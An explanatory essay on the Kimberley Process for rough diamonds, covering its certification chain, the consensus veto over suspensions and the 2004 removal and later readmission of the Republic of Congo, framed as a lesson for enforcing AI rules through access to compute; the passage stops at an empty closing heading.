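# Suspension and consensus in the Kimberley Process, and what they teach about enforcing AI rules through access to compute

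## What is the Kimberley Process, and what does a country lose when it is shut out?

The Kimberley Process (KP) is an international certification scheme for rough (uncut and unpolished) diamonds. Participating governments certify that the diamonds leaving their territory have not financed a rebel army's war, and they trade rough diamonds only with one another. The scheme has been in force since 1 January 2003. In December 2026 it had 60 participants representing 86 countries, according to the Indian news agency IANS in *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026); the European Union and its member states count as one participant. The KP is not based on a treaty and has no court or power to fine, but it can exclude a country from the legal trade in rough diamonds. Some proposals for enforcing rules on artificial intelligence rely on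 a similar sanction, the loss of access to advanced chips and data centres, and the KP provides more than twenty years of cases in which governments used such a sanction or failed to.

### From war finance to Interlaken

During the 1990s, rebel movements in Angola, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of Congo sold diamonds to pay for their wars. Geology was part of the reason. Some diamonds sit in volcanic rock and take heavy machinery to extract, but rivers have washed others into beds of gravel and sand, where people dig for them with sieves and pans, so an armed group can earn an income by holding such a stretch of river. In the *Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003), the US Congress estimated that the wars in the three countries had killed about 3.7 million people and displaced more than 6.5 million. Those totals are for wars with several causes, though Congress judged that the fighting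 was largely over diamond areas.

In December 1998 the British campaign group Global Witness publicised how diamond sales enabled the Angolan rebel movement UNITA to keep fighting, and in January 2000 Partnership Africa Canada published similar findings about the rebels in Sierra Leone. A United Nations panel confirmed their findings that March. *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015), by the KP Civil Society Coalition, estimates that conflict diamonds of this kind made up as much as 15 per cent of the world's rough diamonds in the mid and late 1990s, when annual production was worth $10 billion. Diamond companies feared a consumer boycott. So did governments such as Botswana's and Namibia's, whose diamonds were unconnected to any war but looked the same to shoppers.

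The Security Council had meanwhile tried embargoes on single countries. It banned all rough diamonds from Liberia, whose government backed the Sierra Leonean rebels, and allowed stones from Angola and Sierra Leone only with a certificate from the legitimate government. By August 2002 the European Commission had concluded, in its *Proposal for a Council Regulation implementing the Kimberley Process certification scheme* (2002), that these sanctions neither kept conflict diamonds out of the legitimate trade nor stopped the fighting. Smugglers can evade such an embargo by carrying the stones into a neighbouring country and selling them as that country's own.

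In May 2000, South Africa brought governments, companies and campaigners together in the mining town of Kimberley. After thirty months of negotiation, ministers launched the certification scheme at Interlaken, Switzerland, on 5 November 2002. It covers all rough diamonds, wherever they come from, because an official cannot tell by looking at a stone whether it came from a rebel, a thief or a tax evader.

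The three groups that met in Kimberley still run the scheme together, but only governments make the decisions, which they do by consensus. Industry and civil society are observers who can argue their case in meetings. The industry founded the World Diamond Council in July 2000 to represent it, and the council promotes a voluntary chain of warranties in which each seller vouches for the origin of the goods. More than 200 non-governmental organisations had joined the campaign before the launch, and in 2007 they formed the coalition that wrote the guide. Its members sit on working groups, join inspection teams and often supply the evidence of smuggling or violence.

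### One parcel, from the mine to the importer

The KP's founding text, known as the core document, is an annex to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002). It sets minimum standards and makes a longer list of recommendations, and the difference between the two matters at almost every step of a diamond's journey.

When diamonds go from Sierra Leone to India, a digger typically sells them to a dealer, who sells them to an exporter. The Kimberley Process recommends, but does not require, that governments license all of these people. The exporter takes the parcel to the exporting authority, an office that every participant must name. Officials there value the stones and validate a Kimberley Process Certificate, a numbered, forgery-resistant document that lists the exporter, the importer, the weight in carats, the value in US dollars and, if all the stones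 come from one country, the country of origin. The parcel must travel in a tamper-resistant container.

On arrival, India's importing authority must demand the certificate and promptly send Sierra Leone a confirmation of receipt, which repeats the certificate number, the number of parcels, the carat weight and the names of importer and exporter. If somebody added or removed stones on the way, the figures in the confirmation should differ from those on the certificate. Both countries also report their trade each year, and a mismatch between their totals could reveal tampering that the confirmation missed. The original certificate must stay accessible for at least three years.

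Inspection is the weak point at the Indian end, because the core document only recommends looking at the seals and opening the container. Some national laws do require unbroken seals, and the civil society coalition describes checking the contents against the certificate as the importing authority's responsibility.

A larger gap arises before the diamonds are first exported. The certificate describes a shipment, not individual stones, so it is only as reliable as the exporting government's knowledge of where the shipment came from. If a smuggler brought the diamonds over the border last week and a dealer passed them off as local, the certificate will be genuine but give the wrong origin. Later sales make the origin even harder to trace, because traders sort and mix stones from several countries, and a certificate for a mixed parcel need not name those countries. Once a diamond is cut and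 polished, the scheme no longer covers it.

### What counts as a conflict diamond

The core document defines conflict diamonds as "rough diamonds used by rebel movements or their allies to finance ...". The definition also refers to the UN resolutions of the time, which dealt with Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia.

Read literally, this definition leaves out anything a government does. If soldiers drive miners off a diamond field, kill some of them and sell the diamonds they find through a state company, the stones still qualify for a certificate. So do diamonds that fund a government's own war. Congress had already named "rebels and state actors" as users of diamond money in the findings of its 2003 act, but the scheme it adopted covers only rebels. The UK government has since told fellow participants that the definition "is not enough". The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, wants the definition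 to include diamonds linked to systematic or widespread violence by state actors, according to its *Kimberley Process* (2025). Efforts to widen the wording have failed repeatedly, most recently at the New Delhi meeting of December 2026, as IDEX Online reported in *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*.

By its own definition, the KP has nearly finished its work. The civil society coalition put conflict diamonds at less than 1 per cent of production in 2015 and gave the scheme part of the credit. It is hard to know how much the scheme contributed, because the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended in 2002, before the first certificate was issued. When participants lifted an embargo on the Central African Republic in November 2024, no diamonds in the world still carried the "conflict" designation, according to the trade magazine JCK in *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo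 on Central African Republic*.

### The ban on trade with outsiders

Certificates alone would give the scheme little force, because a country could sell diamonds without them. Under Section III(c) of the core document, each participant should therefore ensure that no rough diamonds enter its territory from a country outside the scheme or leave for one. This ban keeps out uncertified stones, and it also means that a country that loses its membership stands to lose its rough diamond trade with participants.

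The text uses the word "should", and all its provisions are recommendations. They bind a participant only through its own laws. In the EU that law is Regulation 2368/2002. Its annex lists the participants and their authorities, and the European Commission updates it. In the United States it is the Clean Diamond Trade Act, which requires the President to prohibit the import or export of any rough diamond from outside the KP's controls. Wilful violators risk up to ten years in prison. The Secretary of State identifies the participants, and the President may exempt a country from the ban for up to a year at a time if he finds that the national interest requires it.

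When the KP shuts a country out, very little happens until governments change their own lists and their customs officers act on them. This also leaves each government some room to be stricter or more lenient than the KP.

National bans of this sort would ordinarily break world trade law. As JCK explained in 2003, a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must offer the same conditions to all its trading partners and cannot refuse from one country a product that it accepts from another. Refusing diamonds from non-participants is precisely that. The KP's supporters therefore asked for an exemption, and the WTO's General Council granted a waiver on 15 May 2003, with effect back to 1 January. According to the White House's *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003), it sets aside three provisions of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade:

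- Article I:1, the duty to treat all members equally;
- Article XI:1, the general prohibition on import and export bans;
- Article XIII:1, the rule that any permitted restriction must apply to all countries alike.

It does so only for measures that are necessary to stop trade in rough diamonds with non-participants.

The waiver is temporary. The General Council has extended it several times, according to the legal notes in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, and the latest extension runs to 31 December 2030. The WTO's *Annual Report* lists 21 members under that decision, including Russia and Ukraine. The EU cites the waiver as the legal justification for its diamond regulation in a WTO notification, *European Union #229 (v.4)* (2024). The United States depends on the waiver more heavily, because the Clean Diamond Trade Act and its ban stay in effect only while the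 President can certify that a WTO waiver, or a binding Security Council decision to the same effect, is in force.

### What exclusion costs

The KP is a trade-access club, a group of states that reserves a valuable kind of trade for members who keep its rules. The design depends on a benefit that members can withhold from outsiders, which for the KP is, at least on paper, access to diamond buyers. Many international agreements lack such a benefit. For example, a country that stays out of a climate treaty still enjoys whatever cooling the treaty brings, so the members have little to threaten it with. Access to diamond buyers also becomes more valuable as the club grows, since each new member is one fewer buyer for those outside. According to a ReliefWeb notice from early 2003, 64 governments were in the scheme, and nearly every country that matters to the diamond trade has since joined.

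The trade is concentrated enough to make the threat serious. *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (IANS, 2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of the world's diamonds are cut and polished in India, which imported about 106 million carats of rough diamonds in 2025, worth around $11 billion. A producer that cannot legally ship to India loses access to most of the industry that could cut and polish its stones. In 2015 the civil society coalition named Belgium, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United States as the other main cutting and trading centres, and all four are in the KP, Belgium through the EU. Congress found in 2003 that Americans bought most of the world's diamonds. That finding is old, but the United States remains a key retail market.

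Some producers' economies would be badly hurt. Diamonds typically bring Botswana about a third of its national revenue, according to Reuters in *Botswana seeing soft recovery in diamond demand, mines minister says* (2026). Angola sold 17.7 million carats in 2025 for $1.8 billion, as IDEX Online reported in *WFDB Chief Urges Angola to Build Diamond Midstream*. A country that cuts diamonds would suffer too, because the ban also stops members from exporting rough stones to outsiders. India's diamond sector directly employs over a million people, and without legal imports of rough stones most of them would have nothing to work on.

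All of this assumes that an excluded country's diamonds stay there, but diamonds are unusually easy to smuggle. A carat is a fifth of a gram, so India's entire imports for 2025 weighed about 21 tonnes, roughly one lorry load. They cost $104 a carat on average. At that price, a 200-gram pouch of diamonds is worth about $100,000, and a pouch of good gemstones is worth far more. A smuggler who gets the pouch into a neighbouring participant country, and finds a dealer there willing to say the diamonds are local, can get a valid certificate for them.

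Sierra Leone's official diamond exports give some idea of how much can move this way. They rose from $1 million in 1999 to $141 million in 2007. The civil society coalition presents the rise as diamonds coming into the legal trade, though some of it surely reflects the return of peace and of mining. Even so, $1 million is implausibly little for a country whose rebels were financing a war with diamonds, and most of the stones must have left by other routes.

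How much exclusion hurts a country depends on how it mines its diamonds. Botswana's come from a few large industrial mines whose owners could hardly smuggle out a year's production, so it would bear the full effect of a ban. In a country whose diamonds come from thousands of diggers near a porous border, the treasury loses its export taxes and licensed exporters lose their business, but the diggers and smugglers can keep selling, probably at a worse price.

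## Who can suspend a participant, and what does the consensus rule require?

Only the participants, acting together, can suspend a fellow participant. They decide by consensus, so a country facing suspension can normally block it. The core document does not give the power to suspend to any court, secretariat or committee, and its original version does not mention suspension or expulsion.

### The missing clause

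Section VI of the core document, in the 2002 text annexed to a Council of the European Union regulation, covers membership, inspections and disputes. Section VI(8) opens the scheme to all applicants "willing and able" to fulfil its requirements. The section has no procedure for applying this entry test again later, and it names nobody who could decide that a participant no longer meets it.

The compliance provisions end with a report on a review mission and set out no penalty. Under Section VI(16), a participant that is worried about another may tell the Chair, who must inform everyone without delay and start a dialogue. Under Section VI(13), the Plenary can ask a country for more information if the Chair recommends it, or send a review mission where there are "credible indications of significant non-compliance". Section VI(14) requires the inspected country's consent to the mission, and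 the Chair must get its consent again for the team's size, members, terms of reference and timetable. Under Section VI(15), a report goes to the Chair and the country within three weeks of the mission's end, and is then posted on a part of the KP website that is closed to the public. Everyone involved should keep the matter strictly confidential.

The omission fits the preamble, in which governments acknowledged that "state sovereignty should be fully respected" and committed themselves to consensus.

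Participants amended the core document in November 2013, but apparently did not add a power to suspend or expel. The final communiqué from that year's Plenary in Johannesburg lists no such power (Kimberley Process, 2013). The amendments turned a number of recommendations into minimum requirements by moving them into a new annex, which the communiqué describes as strengthening the scheme "within its current remit". A review committee had also examined how the KP makes decisions, but it ended without consensus on any change.

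Yet the KP had already shut countries out. One possible justification is the text's definition of a participant as a state "for which the Certification Scheme is effective". If a country has not passed the necessary laws, the scheme is arguably not effective there, so the country does not belong on the list of participants, and the ban on trade with outsiders applies to it without any further decision. Lebanon fits this reasoning well. According to the KP Civil Society Coalition, the KP dropped Lebanon from the list in 2004 because it had not enacted the legislation, and readmitted it in 2005 once it had. The removal of the Republic of Congo, also in 2004, needs a looser reading, since the complaint was about diamonds the country could not account for. Participants now seem to accept that the KP has this power. The Kimberley Process' *Committee on Participation and Chairmanship*, a page on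 the KP's website, lists removal as a possible result of failing to comply.

### One objection is enough

Under Section VI(5), participants "are to reach decisions by consensus", and if consensus "proves to be impossible, the Chair is to conduct consultations". In practice, the Chair talks to the delegations and tries again to reach consensus. These talks have no deadline, and no vote follows them.

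Rule 42 of the Kimberley Process' *Rules of Procedure of Meetings of the Plenary* (2003) defines consensus as the absence of a formal objection from any participant present at the decision. A government that dislikes a measure can therefore let it pass by staying silent, and a government that stays away cannot block it. The Chair needs only a third of the participants to open a meeting. At the New Delhi Plenary of December 2026, 51 of the 60 took part, according to IANS. Any participant present can block a decision without giving a reason, and Rule 42 makes no exception for a country whose own conduct is under discussion.

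Under a consensus rule, proposals can fail often even when each participant is unlikely to object. If each of 60 participants independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, a proposal would pass about 55 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent each, it would pass less than one time in twenty. The true odds are better because real objections are not independent: allies tend to object together, and most governments have no stake in most cases. But when the proposal is to suspend a participant, at least one government has a very strong reason to object.

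The veto also covers what the Plenary may discuss. Any participant or observer can propose an item for the provisional agenda, but the Plenary must adopt the final agenda by consensus at the start of each session. After Russia invaded Ukraine, many participants wanted to discuss whether Russian diamonds were helping to pay for the invasion, but the KP did not take up the item, as Rubel & Ménasché's *Kimberley Process rejects efforts to put Russia on Agenda* reported. A participant can also request a special session, but a third of the others must support the request, and a single objection within fourteen working days defeats it.

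Between meetings, the KP can decide by written procedure. The Chair circulates a text, which takes effect if nobody objects before the deadline. Participants used this procedure in May 2013 to suspend the Central African Republic's diamond trade and in June to admit Mali.

The World Diamond Council's *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process* defends consensus by arguing that governments are most likely to stand by a decision they agreed to, and that the scheme works only if every country meets the minimum requirements. The KP relies on national laws, so a government that lost a vote could decline to change its own. This is a good argument for consensus on the rules, but a weaker one for consensus on suspensions, because other countries' customs officers can turn away a suspended country's parcels without its agreement. Those countries still need one another's cooperation, since a single large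 trading centre that kept buying could undo much of the ban.

Changing the consensus rule also requires consensus. Section VI(17) requires it for changes to the core document, and changes to the rules of procedure need a Plenary decision, which is also made by consensus. Ian Smillie, a former KP insider, proposed falling back on a majority vote when consensus fails (Smillie (2010), in *Paddles for Kimberley*), but any country that wants to keep its veto can block this reform. The Plenary adopted updated rules of procedure in 2021, according to the Kimberley Process' *Working Groups*, but admitting a country still requires consensus (Kimberley Process, *Admission of new Participants*).

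### From a complaint to a suspension

Participants wrote down a procedure for serious breaches only after the removals of 2004. In 2008 they adopted guidelines for the Participation Committee, which judges whether a country still meets the requirements, and they revised the guidelines in 2012. (The civil society coalition dates the agreement on a suspension mechanism to 2007.) The committee can recommend "interim measures", as the guidelines' title puts it, but it cannot impose anything.

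The previous year's KP Chair leads the Committee on Participation and Chairmanship. Its members are former KP Chairs and representatives of the World Diamond Council and the civil society coalition, so industry and campaigners have a place at this stage that they lack when the Plenary decides. The committee has had its current name since 2013, when it merged with the committee that vets candidates for the chairmanship.

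A case moves through the guidelines in six steps:

1. Somebody refers the case to the committee. It draws mainly on the findings of the KP's working groups on monitoring and on statistics.
2. The committee decides, as a rule within 30 days, whether it sees serious non-compliance.
3. The country replies.
4. A review mission goes to the country.
5. The committee and the country agree on a programme for putting things right.
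6. If that fails, the committee can propose a trade suspension as a last resort. It puts the proposal to the country first and to the Plenary afterwards.

The accused country has a say in most of these steps. It can refuse the mission and the programme, and if the case reaches the Plenary, it can object there. The guidelines add structure and some time pressure to the core document, but they do not change the veto. They also lack a clear threshold. In 2015, the KP Civil Society Coalition complained that the KP had never defined "serious non-compliance".

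Most breaches are far less serious. For example, according to the Kimberley Process's public summaries of the committee's calls, the committee learned in March 2013 that Indonesia, South Korea and New Zealand had not submitted their trade statistics for one quarter of the previous year, and its chair contacted them and encouraged them to do so. The KP has responded to long delays by posting a notice on its public website.

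Ghana provides an example of a programme agreed with the country. In October 2006, UN experts reported that diamonds from rebel-held parts of neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire were reaching world markets through Ghana. A review mission visited in March 2007, before the guidelines existed, and recommended that Ghana keep its place because its government was making a coordinated effort to improve its controls. In return, an independent expert examined every shipment before export to confirm that the stones were Ghanaian. The KP ended this supervision in 2011. Ghana kept trading throughout, and buyers had better evidence of the stones' origin than a certificate alone.

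The KP Civil Society Coalition counts the Central African Republic's suspension in May 2013 as the first use of the mechanism. Rebels had overthrown the government two months earlier. According to AWDC's *Kimberley Process Administrative Decision on the Central African Republic (Temporary Suspension)*, a notice from Antwerp's diamond trade body, the KP concluded that the country could not meet the minimum requirements and that conditions on the ground ruled out further checks. The sequence of mission and programme was now impossible, so participants went straight to suspension, the last resort. JCK reported at the time that nobody objected. The case was easy by the KP's standards because the stones fitted the definition of conflict diamonds and the government the definition was meant to protect had already fallen.

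Resuming trade also takes several stages. In its November 2013 communiqué, the Kimberley Process Plenary asked for similar steps from three countries that were not trading. The country draws up a plan to repair its controls, and other participants offer technical help. A review mission then checks the results. If participants are satisfied, they agree that trade can resume, and another visit follows some months later. Côte d'Ivoire had promised to invite one six months after its first legal exports.

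Each of these stages can stall, and a country that has done everything it can may still be unable to prove it. The Central African Republic had presented a plan by then, but the Plenary judged the country too dangerous for a mission, so nobody could verify the plan on the ground. The monitoring group had to rely on satellite images of the mines.

### Four ways to stop a country's trade

The KP has excluded countries by removing them, suspending their trade, or accepting a suspension that the country announced itself. The UN Security Council can also impose an embargo from outside the scheme. In each case, the country's legal exports of rough diamonds should stop. These measures differ in who decides, whether the country keeps its seat, and what it takes to resume trade.

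| | Who decides | Place in the KP | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Participants, though the core document has no procedure for it | Lost | Readmission, by consensus |
| Trade suspension | Participants, by consensus | Kept | A new decision, by consensus |
| Self-suspension | The country itself | Kept | No rule; in Venezuela's case the Plenary demanded a review mission |
| UN embargo | The Security Council | The embargo does not affect it | A new decision of the Security Council |

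A suspended country is still a participant, and nothing in Rule 42 takes away its right to object, whether to a harsher measure against itself or to an unrelated proposal that other governments badly want. A removed country has to apply for readmission and has no vote on its own application. A trade suspension can also be narrower than a removal, because participants can limit it to diamonds from one area.

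Self-suspension developed outside the rules. Brazil stopped its exports for six months in 2006 after investigators found fraud, and resumed them once it had reformed its controls. Venezuela announced in 2008 that it would stop trading but remain a participant. In April 2013, according to the Kimberley Process summaries, the members of the Participation Committee agreed that the KP's rules and guidelines did not provide for this status, and they considered recommending an ordinary suspension instead. That November, the Plenary had the Chair state on the KP's website that Venezuela could not trade in rough diamonds. It also required a review mission before Venezuela could take part fully again, so the country could no longer simply reverse its own decision.

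Unlike the KP, the Security Council can act without consensus. Nine of its fifteen members must vote in favour, and only the five permanent members have a veto, so a country such as Liberia or Côte d'Ivoire cannot block an embargo alone. A binding embargo applies to every UN member, including those outside the KP.

The Security Council banned Liberia's diamonds in 2001, before the certification scheme took effect, and Liberia became a participant only later. The work of the Council and the Kimberley Process continued to overlap. When the Plenary considered a March 2013 review visit to Liberia, it referred to a Security Council resolution from the previous year.

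Côte d'Ivoire was already a KP participant when the UN imposed sanctions on it. In the civil conflict that followed an attempted coup in 2002, rebels held all its diamond areas, so the government banned exports before the UN acted. Smuggling continued, and UN experts valued the country's output at up to $23 million a year, an important income for the rebels. After the war, the KP inspected the country in the autumn of 2013 and found that it had met the requirements as far as possible under an embargo. The Plenary asked its Chair to send the results to the UN. The Security Council, which has no consensus rule, lifted the embargo on 29 April 2014 and cited the country's progress towards implementing the KP's scheme, according to AWDC.

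### What happens when nobody agrees

Whether a consensus rule is lenient depends on the default outcome, which is whatever continues to apply when participants cannot reach a decision.

Under the consensus rule, a proposal to suspend a trading country fails if one participant objects. No other decision replaces it, so the country keeps trading and its certificates remain valid. The objection can come from an ally, or from the country itself if its delegation is in the room.

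If a suspended country reforms its controls and most participants want to readmit it, a single objection still keeps the suspension in force. The objector may doubt the reforms, or may have a quarrel with the country over something else. Before the suspension, the country or one of its friends could have protected it with a veto. Neither can end the suspension now, because an objection can only block a decision.

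Consensus therefore makes it hard both to suspend a participant and to lift a suspension, so one would expect suspensions to be rare and long. Participants suspended the Central African Republic in May 2013 and lifted the suspension only in November 2024. The length of the suspension does not prove that the veto was to blame, because fighting also continued in much of the country, but the consensus rule made it no easier to end it sooner.

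A country that vetoes its own suspension keeps its legal standing, but importing governments may still tighten their own rules and wary buyers may go elsewhere. The country may therefore prefer to accept a milder measure, such as a review mission or a repair programme. Governments that want action usually have to rely on this preference, because they can only obtain measures that the accused country finds more tolerable than the consequences of refusing. Such measures will sometimes be enough to fix the problem, but probably not where a government profits from the abuse.

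Participants can also change the default through the wording of a decision. A suspension with a fixed end date would lapse unless everyone agreed to renew it, so the suspended country could wait and then block the renewal. Supervised exports instead make no trade the default for each shipment. Ghana remained a participant in good standing while its exports were supervised, but a shipment could not leave until an expert had confirmed its origin.

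All this assumes that participants know what the default is, and in 2011 they did not. They were trying to agree on terms for diamond exports from Zimbabwe's Marange fields, which were then under special KP controls. JCK's *The Kimberley Process at War With Itself* describes how Boaz Hirsch, the Chair for 2010, circulated an agreement, received no objection within the set period and declared it ratified on 18 January. His successor, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of Congo, announced on 4 February that Namibia had objected, though nobody else could recall receiving Namibia's email. On 19 March, Yamba cited "a lack of consensus" and declared that Marange could export.

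Unlike Yamba, who treated trade as the default when participants could not agree, the United States thought the halt should continue. In a statement that JCK quoted that June, the State Department insisted that exports should not proceed until participants had agreed. Section VI(5) could not settle the matter, because it provides only for the Chair to hold consultations, and here the Chair was a party to the dispute. The 2003 rules allow delegations to appeal to the Plenary against a Chair's ruling on a point of order during a meeting, but they do not specify whether the ruling stands if the Plenary cannot agree. Each importing government therefore had to choose an interpretation and instruct its own customs officers, so a parcel from Marange could be legal to import in one country and illegal in another.

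## How was the Republic of Congo removed in 2004 and readmitted in 2007?

In July 2004 the KP's Canadian Chair, Tim Martin, took the Republic of Congo (also called Congo-Brazzaville, after its capital) off the list of participants, because inspectors had found it exporting about a hundred times more diamonds than it could mine. Most of the stones probably came from the much larger Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), across the river. No participant vetoed the removal, mainly because Martin does not seem to have asked participants to decide on it. They readmitted the Republic of Congo in November 2007.

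### Admission on paper

Many governments had no diamond law when the scheme started in January 2003, and the KP tolerated this for some months. Christian Dietrich, who researched conflict diamonds at a Belgian institute, recalled in The Christian Science Monitor's *Diamond trade cleans up* that to join, "all you had to do was send them a postcard".

In April 2003 participants set 31 May as the final deadline for governments to submit their documents. A new Participation Committee would then advise the Chair, Abbey Chikane of South Africa, on which countries to confirm. According to Rapaport News' *New List of Kimberley Process Member Countries* (2003), the committee consisted of seven participants (Angola, Canada, the European Community, Israel, Russia, South Africa and the United States), the World Diamond Council, and two campaign groups that shared a seat, Global Witness and Partnership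 Africa Canada.

Chikane published the result on 31 July. His list had 40 entries, whereas the KP's annual report had counted 52 participants in April (United Nations, *Letter dated 9 December 2003 from the Permanent Representative of South Africa*, 2003). IDEX Online (2003) named 23 states that had not qualified, including two diamond producers, Brazil and Ghana. The ban on trading with the 23 states began a month later. Brazil and Ghana qualified within about a year.

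Congo passed this check because it had issued the necessary regulations, but nobody had assessed whether it enforced them, as Global Witness (2004) later pointed out. The committee and the Chair checked only whether countries had the required rules in place, and they mistakenly confirmed Lebanon, which had not passed its law.

Congo already had a reputation for exporting its neighbours' diamonds. In October 2003, when participants agreed on a system of voluntary inspections, both Congo and the DRC said they were willing in principle to host one. The Kinshasa newspaper Le Phare reported that the DRC had complained about Congo to the Canadian team running the KP, according to the *Press Review* of MONUC, the UN mission in the DRC.

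### Five days in Congo

The review mission visited from 31 May to 4 June 2004, with the government's consent. Chikane, who had chaired the KP until the end of 2003, led the team. OODA Loop (2004) lists Canada, Israel, the World Diamond Council and Partnership Africa Canada among those who supplied experts.

The team mainly checked whether Congo was exporting more diamonds than it could legitimately export, given what it mined, imported and had in stock. Congo was exporting about 5.2 million carats a year and had reported neither production nor imports, so the team compared its exports with an estimate of how much it could mine. Other Facets (2004), Partnership Africa Canada's newsletter, puts that capacity at 55,000 carats a year.

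Officials insisted that all the diamonds were Congolese and that most came from the Likouala region. The inspectors interviewed officials and dealers, then searched for the mines from a chartered aircraft for several hours, but found no mining in Likouala. An Israeli company had a contract to develop an industrial mine, but work had not begun. The capacity estimate of 55,000 carats was surely rough, but even ten times that amount would have left nearly nine-tenths of the exports unexplained.

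The Associated Press obtained the mission's confidential report. Balint-Kurti's *Smuggled African diamonds entering market through UAE and Switzerland, investigators say* described how Congo used these two smaller trading centres to avoid the stricter controls in Antwerp. The prices were odd too. In Switzerland, the stones' declared value averaged $0.98 a carat, against a market average of $75.90. That comparison may overstate the gap, because diamonds from the DRC are cheap, but $0.98 is still far too low given that the DRC's official exports averaged about $24 a carat in 2003. The inspectors suspected that Congolese officials were evading taxes and hiding revenue.

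Swiss officials had noticed the low values and told the KP they were uneasy, but said they could not refuse the parcels because the certificates were in order.

The mission concluded that almost all the diamonds Congo exported had entered the country without official documents, and that nobody could guarantee they included no conflict diamonds. It did not find that Congo was selling conflict diamonds, and the inspectors do not appear to have traced any parcel to a rebel group. The breach they established was a failure of controls, since Congo was certifying stones as its own when it did not know, or would not say, where they came from.

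### The Chair's notice of 9 July

On 9 July, five weeks after the mission ended, Martin published a new list of participants that left out Congo. He argued that the removal was "necessary to safeguard the credibility and integrity" of the scheme.

The evidence suggests that Martin, as Chair, made the decision to remove Congo himself. Global Witness praised "action taken today by the Chair", and the World Diamond Council backed "the Chairman's decision", according to IDEX Online's *WDC Endorses Kimberley Process Chair Decision on RoC* (2004). The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1459/2004* (2004) gives only the Chair's notice as the basis for taking Congo off the EU's list. Martin may well have consulted other governments in private. He also chaired the Participation Committee, but its terms of reference covered only applicants, so it had no mandate to advise him on an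 existing participant. The KP acknowledged this gap in its next annual report, which Canada sent to the General Assembly in the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 November 2004 from the Permanent Representative of Canada* (2004).

Martin had only weak authority to remove the Republic of Congo. The core document did not mention removal, and the KP had handled an earlier case differently. After a coup in the Central African Republic in March 2003, the Plenary sent a review mission and instructed the Chair to put a proposal on the country's status to the participants. Martin's best argument was probably that the Chair kept the list. Participants had left it to Chikane to confirm the list in 2003, and in April 2004 the KP had corrected it by taking Lebanon off. But anyone could verify that Lebanon had no law, while deciding that a country was failing to enforce its law required much more judgement.

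Martin published a list instead of proposing a decision, so Congo had nothing to veto. The next Plenary was more than three months away, and any participant could have blocked a request for a special session. The notice also reversed the default, so Congo now stayed out unless everyone agreed to readmit it.

The notice had force only because other governments accepted it. In the British parliament, a Foreign Office minister supported the expulsion and offered to consider technical help for Congo (Hansard, 2004). The EU took until 17 August to put the change into its own law. In October the Plenary adopted the annual report that recorded the removal, in effect approving it after the fact. By then Congo was no longer a participant and could not object.

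That Plenary also made the shortcut harder to repeat by requiring the Chair to seek the Participation Committee's advice when a participant breaks the rules. The 2008 guidelines added further steps. The Christian Science Monitor had already warned that future Chairs might be less aggressive than Canada.

### Brazzaville's objections

Louis-Marie Djama, an official at Congo's mining ministry, called the removal "arbitrary" and accused other participants, particularly the DRC, of conspiring against his country (Balint-Kurti, 2004, *Congo Suspended From World*). He also said he could not see what conflict diamonds could enter Congo.

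The mines minister, Philippe Mvouo, complained about the procedure instead. According to BBC News' *Congo anger at diamond suspension* (2004), he said the Chair had ignored the KP's rules on the right to respond, mediation and confidentiality. He had a point about confidentiality, since the Associated Press published the mission's findings on the day of the removal, though it is not known who leaked them. His other two complaints are harder to judge. Global Witness said at the time that Congo and KP officials were discussing the allegations, but the KP did not yet have a written procedure for removal.

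The government's factual case was weak and inconsistent. It told the inspectors that every exported stone was Congolese, yet within days of their visit Mvouo conceded that diamonds were "being smuggled in" and that the borders were hard to control (Robinson 2004, *Congo Confirms Cannot Stop Illegal Diamond Trafficking*).

### Was Congo the first?

Press reports from that month disagree on whether Congo was the first country to be suspended. JCK's *Congo Booted From Kimberley Process* said it was, while the Associated Press counted it as the third. Robinson (2004), in *KP Suspends RoC Membership Over Diamond Smuggling*, names the other two as the Central African Republic and Lebanon.

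It is doubtful whether the Central African Republic was suspended after the coup. The KP's report for 2003 describes a review of the country's status but no suspension. The inspectors who went there in June 2003 were satisfied with its controls, and the country was on the list of 31 July, so any halt in its trade was short.

The Republic of Congo was the first participant to lose its place in the Kimberley Process (KP) for what it did in practice, and The Christian Science Monitor was right to call it the first country sanctioned for illegal diamond trading. Lebanon was removed earlier, in April 2004 according to the KP and in March according to the Associated Press. But its removal, much like the omission of 23 states from the 2003 list, corrected an admission that should not have happened.

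### Where the diamonds went

Some of the trade apparently moved to the DRC's legal export offices. The DRC announced new diamond trading offices in three producing regions. Its official exports rose by 30 per cent between 10 and 30 July, according to Other Facets. The KP reported that they reached $81 million in July, about $20 million more than before.

The removal probably helped the DRC, but by less than the headline figure suggests. The timing fits, and the DRC had long complained that its stones were leaving through Brazzaville, where taxes were lower. But July tends to be a strong month, and the DRC's licensed dealers had also increased their exports from about $35 million in June 2003 to $49 million in July 2003, when the Republic of Congo was still trading freely. World prices for rough diamonds were also rising in 2004 (Other Facets, 2005).

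Congo announced in early August that it had stopped all diamond exports. But Lebanese customs data for the following year show imports of rough diamonds from Congo worth $90 million in February and $66 million in March (Global Witness, 2005). The total of $156 million is nearly three times the $53.8 million in exports Congo had declared for the fourteen months to May 2004.

It is unclear how many diamonds these figures represent. Both monthly totals are suspiciously round, and the customs category was industrial diamonds, normally the cheapest kind. A Lebanese official confirmed to Global Witness that the stones came from Congo, but said somebody had inflated their value and an investigation was under way. The data could reflect real smuggling, a fraud that used diamonds as a pretext for moving money, or both.

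Neither country was then a participant, so the KP's rules did not forbid this trade. They did forbid an earlier $15 million shipment, which Congo sent to Lebanon in May 2004, when Congo was still a participant but Lebanon no longer was. Excluded countries can trade with one another, but this does them little good unless one of them can get the stones back into the legal market. Lebanon was applying to rejoin in 2005, and if readmitted it could export its stocks with valid certificates. Global Witness therefore urged the KP to keep Lebanon out until it had declared its stocks and explained the imports. Lebanon rejoined later that year.

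### The way back

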